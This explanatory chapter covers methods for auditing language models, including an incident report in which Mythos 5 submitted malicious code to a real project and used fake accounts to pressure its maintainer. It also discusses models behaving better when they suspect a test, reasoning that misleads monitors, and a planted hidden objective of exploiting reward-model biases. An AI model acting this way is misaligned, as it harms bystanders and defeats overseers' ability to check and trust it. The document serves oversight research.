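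To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read the conversations and listed the values. Huang and colleagues defined a value as a normative consideration that guides how the model chooses a response, whether or not the response states it. When a user complains that a job doesn't match its description, Claude's suggestion to reshape the role might be labelled "personal agency", while a suggestion to treat the mismatch as a chance to learn might be labelled "professional growth". Human reviewers judged the labels accurate in 98.8 per cent of the cases they checked. This means the labels were reasonable, but not that another reader would have picked the same ones.

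The method produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Three-quarters of the values each made up less than 0.04 per cent of occurrences.

To find out which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred in a task, $O$, with how often it would occur if values and tasks were unrelated, $E$:

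$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1 - p_{\text{value}})(1 - p_{\text{task}})}}$$

Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 recorded values come from relationship advice and 2 per cent are "healthy boundaries". By chance, the two should coincide 10 times. If they coincide 40 times, the residual $r$ is 30 divided by √(10 × 0.98 × 0.95), or about 9.8, well above the study's threshold of 4.33. The study did find that "healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" of questions about controversial events. A large residual is good evidence that a link exists but a poor measure of its strength, because the residual rises with the amount of data as well as with the strength of the link. Ten times as many conversations in the same proportions would give a residual of 31.

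The frequencies don't show which values Claude would prioritise. A model that people use to write business letters will often express professionalism, whatever its priorities. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that a Claude model might be predisposed to find helpfulness in another Claude model's replies. Claude also tended to repeat users' values. When users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1 per cent of supportive replies, but in only 1.2 per cent of strongly resistant ones. An auditor can learn more from the resistant replies, where Claude's values conflicted with the user's. These made up 3.0 per cent of the sample, or about 9,000 conversations, and mostly involved requests for harmful or explicit material.

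Work on this scale can find things that an internal audit would miss because nobody thought to look for them. Labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in only around 0.01 per cent of conversations, led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A stimulus set for an internal audit would include such prompts only if its author already knew about them.

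Analysing real conversations doesn't show whether Claude favours the values it expresses or is only following its instructions. It also requires many such conversations, so it can't inform a decision about whether to release a model.

### When a model suspects a test

Before release, auditors must rely on staged situations, and a model may act differently when it recognises one. Some of the best recent evidence on this comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating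 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue from this summary or, starting from the same summary, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

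With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample when left to continue. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An auditor who had only asked questions would have concluded that the model respected bystanders.

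Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 and two other Claude models showed a clear gap.

The reasoning Mythos 5 wrote while working helps explain its conduct. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning.

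A larger experiment tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. No other model exceeded 8 per cent, and Anthropic's later models were at or near zero.

Those low figures are hard to interpret. The test may exaggerate the danger if a model attacks more freely because it thinks its target is simulated, or hide the danger if the model holds back because it thinks someone is testing its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of samples, while the newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those newer models are better aligned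 or better at recognising tests.

### Reading suspicion from the activations

All these figures on suspicion come from what the models wrote, but a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can detect some of these cases. The tool consists of two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a plain-language description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

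Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. Such support is necessary because the tool's training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation but does not explicitly require them to be true. A description with an invented detail could still score well, so the auditor should treat it as a lead to follow up.

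Finding that a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. To check, the auditor can compute a direction for "this is a test" in the model's activations, subtract it while the model works and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, but not when random directions of the same length are subtracted, the good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's work of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a good example of practical interpretability research.

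Internal readings might also clarify what happened inside Mythos 5. It may have represented the maintainer as a real person throughout and attacked regardless, or it may have represented the maintainer as real when asked and as simulated while it pursued the task. Both would produce the answers and attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded, and they relied heavily on written reasoning and replies. An auditor with access to the activations could fit a probe for whether a person in the text is real, then read it at the direct question and again just before the attack. The remedy would also differ, since only the second explanation would call for correcting the model's beliefs about its situation.

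### A contest between audit methods

The best-known attempt to compare audit methods directly is a game reported by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model an objective that its users would not want. Developers often train chat models by scoring their replies with a second model, called a reward model, which has biases. The researchers trained their model on text describing such biases and trained it to exploit some of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited biases that the text described but that the training had never rewarded.

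Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found its hidden objective. Between them, they read activations with sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and wrote prompts designed to reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

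This result is good evidence that wider access helps an audit but weak evidence about how much of that help comes from activations, although it is often taken as a victory for internal methods. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The data included documents describing the reward models' biases, so a team could make a lot of progress by searching text. With four teams, luck and skill could also account for some of the difference. A fairer design would give some teams only the weights and others only the data.

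Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide part of that comparison using a later benchmark, in which AI agents carried out the whole investigation of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents that could read activations as text did better than the baselines, and they could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. Like the game, this benchmark used a planted fault. An objective that arises by accident may be less distinct, and no one could confirm that the auditors had identified it correctly.

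### How developers use internal evidence now

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards such practical uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from the team's long-term aim of fully explaining a model's mechanisms to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and colleagues report that the DeepMind team made a similar change a year earlier.

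Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reason. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that in one incident at Anthropic, the company's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty arguments made its actions look permissible.

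Anthropic therefore uses activations to investigate incidents and runs production monitors based on methods for translating activations into text. The team does not yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be a primary defence. This approach is sensible because an internal monitor can be useful even if it is too weak to be the sole safeguard. One that misses half of all violations is still worth having if it catches some that a text monitor misses. If the text monitor misses 20 violations in 100 and the internal monitor catches half of those, the number missed falls to 10. The gain would be much smaller if both monitors tended to miss the same violations, so a developer has to measure them together.

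### Using both in one audit

The two approaches differ in what they require and in how they go wrong.

| | Behavioural tests | Internal readings |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Permission to send prompts. Some methods also need token probabilities or records of real use. | The model's weights, or a developer willing to run the analysis. |
| Cost | Low for questionnaires, high for long agent tasks and for checking real conversations. | Low for each text once a probe exists. Most of the work goes into matched texts, labels and controls. |
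| Coverage | Any conduct that the auditor can stage or observe, including conduct nobody expected. | Mostly properties for which the auditor has a direction, but also on texts where the model's output gives nothing away. |
| Typical false alarm | The model misbehaves because it thinks the target is simulated. | A harmless text scores high because it shares a topic or vocabulary with harmful ones. |
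| Typical miss | The model recognises the test and behaves well. | The information lies along other directions, or the model is playing a different character. |
| Claim it can support | In these situations, the model did this in a stated share of cases. | On these texts, the activations contained this information. With steering, changing it changed the output. |

Suppose a company wants an open-weight model to process payments and asks an auditor whether the model will report customers' overpayments. The figures below are invented. The auditor writes 200 simulated tasks, each with one overpaid invoice, and varies the wording and the amounts. The model reports 170 of the 200 overpayments (85 per cent).

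The model may have stayed silent because it detected the overpayment but did not report it, or because it misread the invoice. The auditor has a probe fitted to matched pairs of invoices. It flags 90 per cent of the overpayments the model has detected and 10 per cent of the invoices where the model has detected none. It flags 18 of the 30 silent cases. If $n$ is the number of overpayments that the model detected, then 0.9$n$ + 0.1(30 − $n$) = 18, so $n$ is about 19. In the other 11 or so cases, the model probably failed at reading or arithmetic, so changing its values would not help.

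Next, the auditor subtracts a direction for "this is a test" from the activations and runs the 200 tasks again. The model now reports 140 overpayments. When the auditor subtracts random directions of the same length instead, the model reports 168 on average, and its arithmetic is equally accurate in both cases. So when the model doesn't suspect a test, it will probably report overpayments less often than the original 85 per cent.

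A trial on real invoices can check this. If one invoice in 100 is overpaid, people have to check about 5,000 to find 50 overpayments. Suppose the model reported 36 of those 50, or 72 per cent. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with the 70 per cent from the steered test and about two standard errors below the original 85. Checking only the invoices that the probe flags would be quicker, but it would miss the overpayments that the model never registered and so overstate the reporting rate.

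The auditor can tell the company that, with this system prompt, the model reported 85 per cent of overpayments in tests and 72 per cent in the trial. The auditor can also say that the model had apparently registered nearly two-thirds of the overpayments it didn't report in the tests. The company could then run the same probe on live payments and have a person check every invoice that the probe flags and the model doesn't mention.
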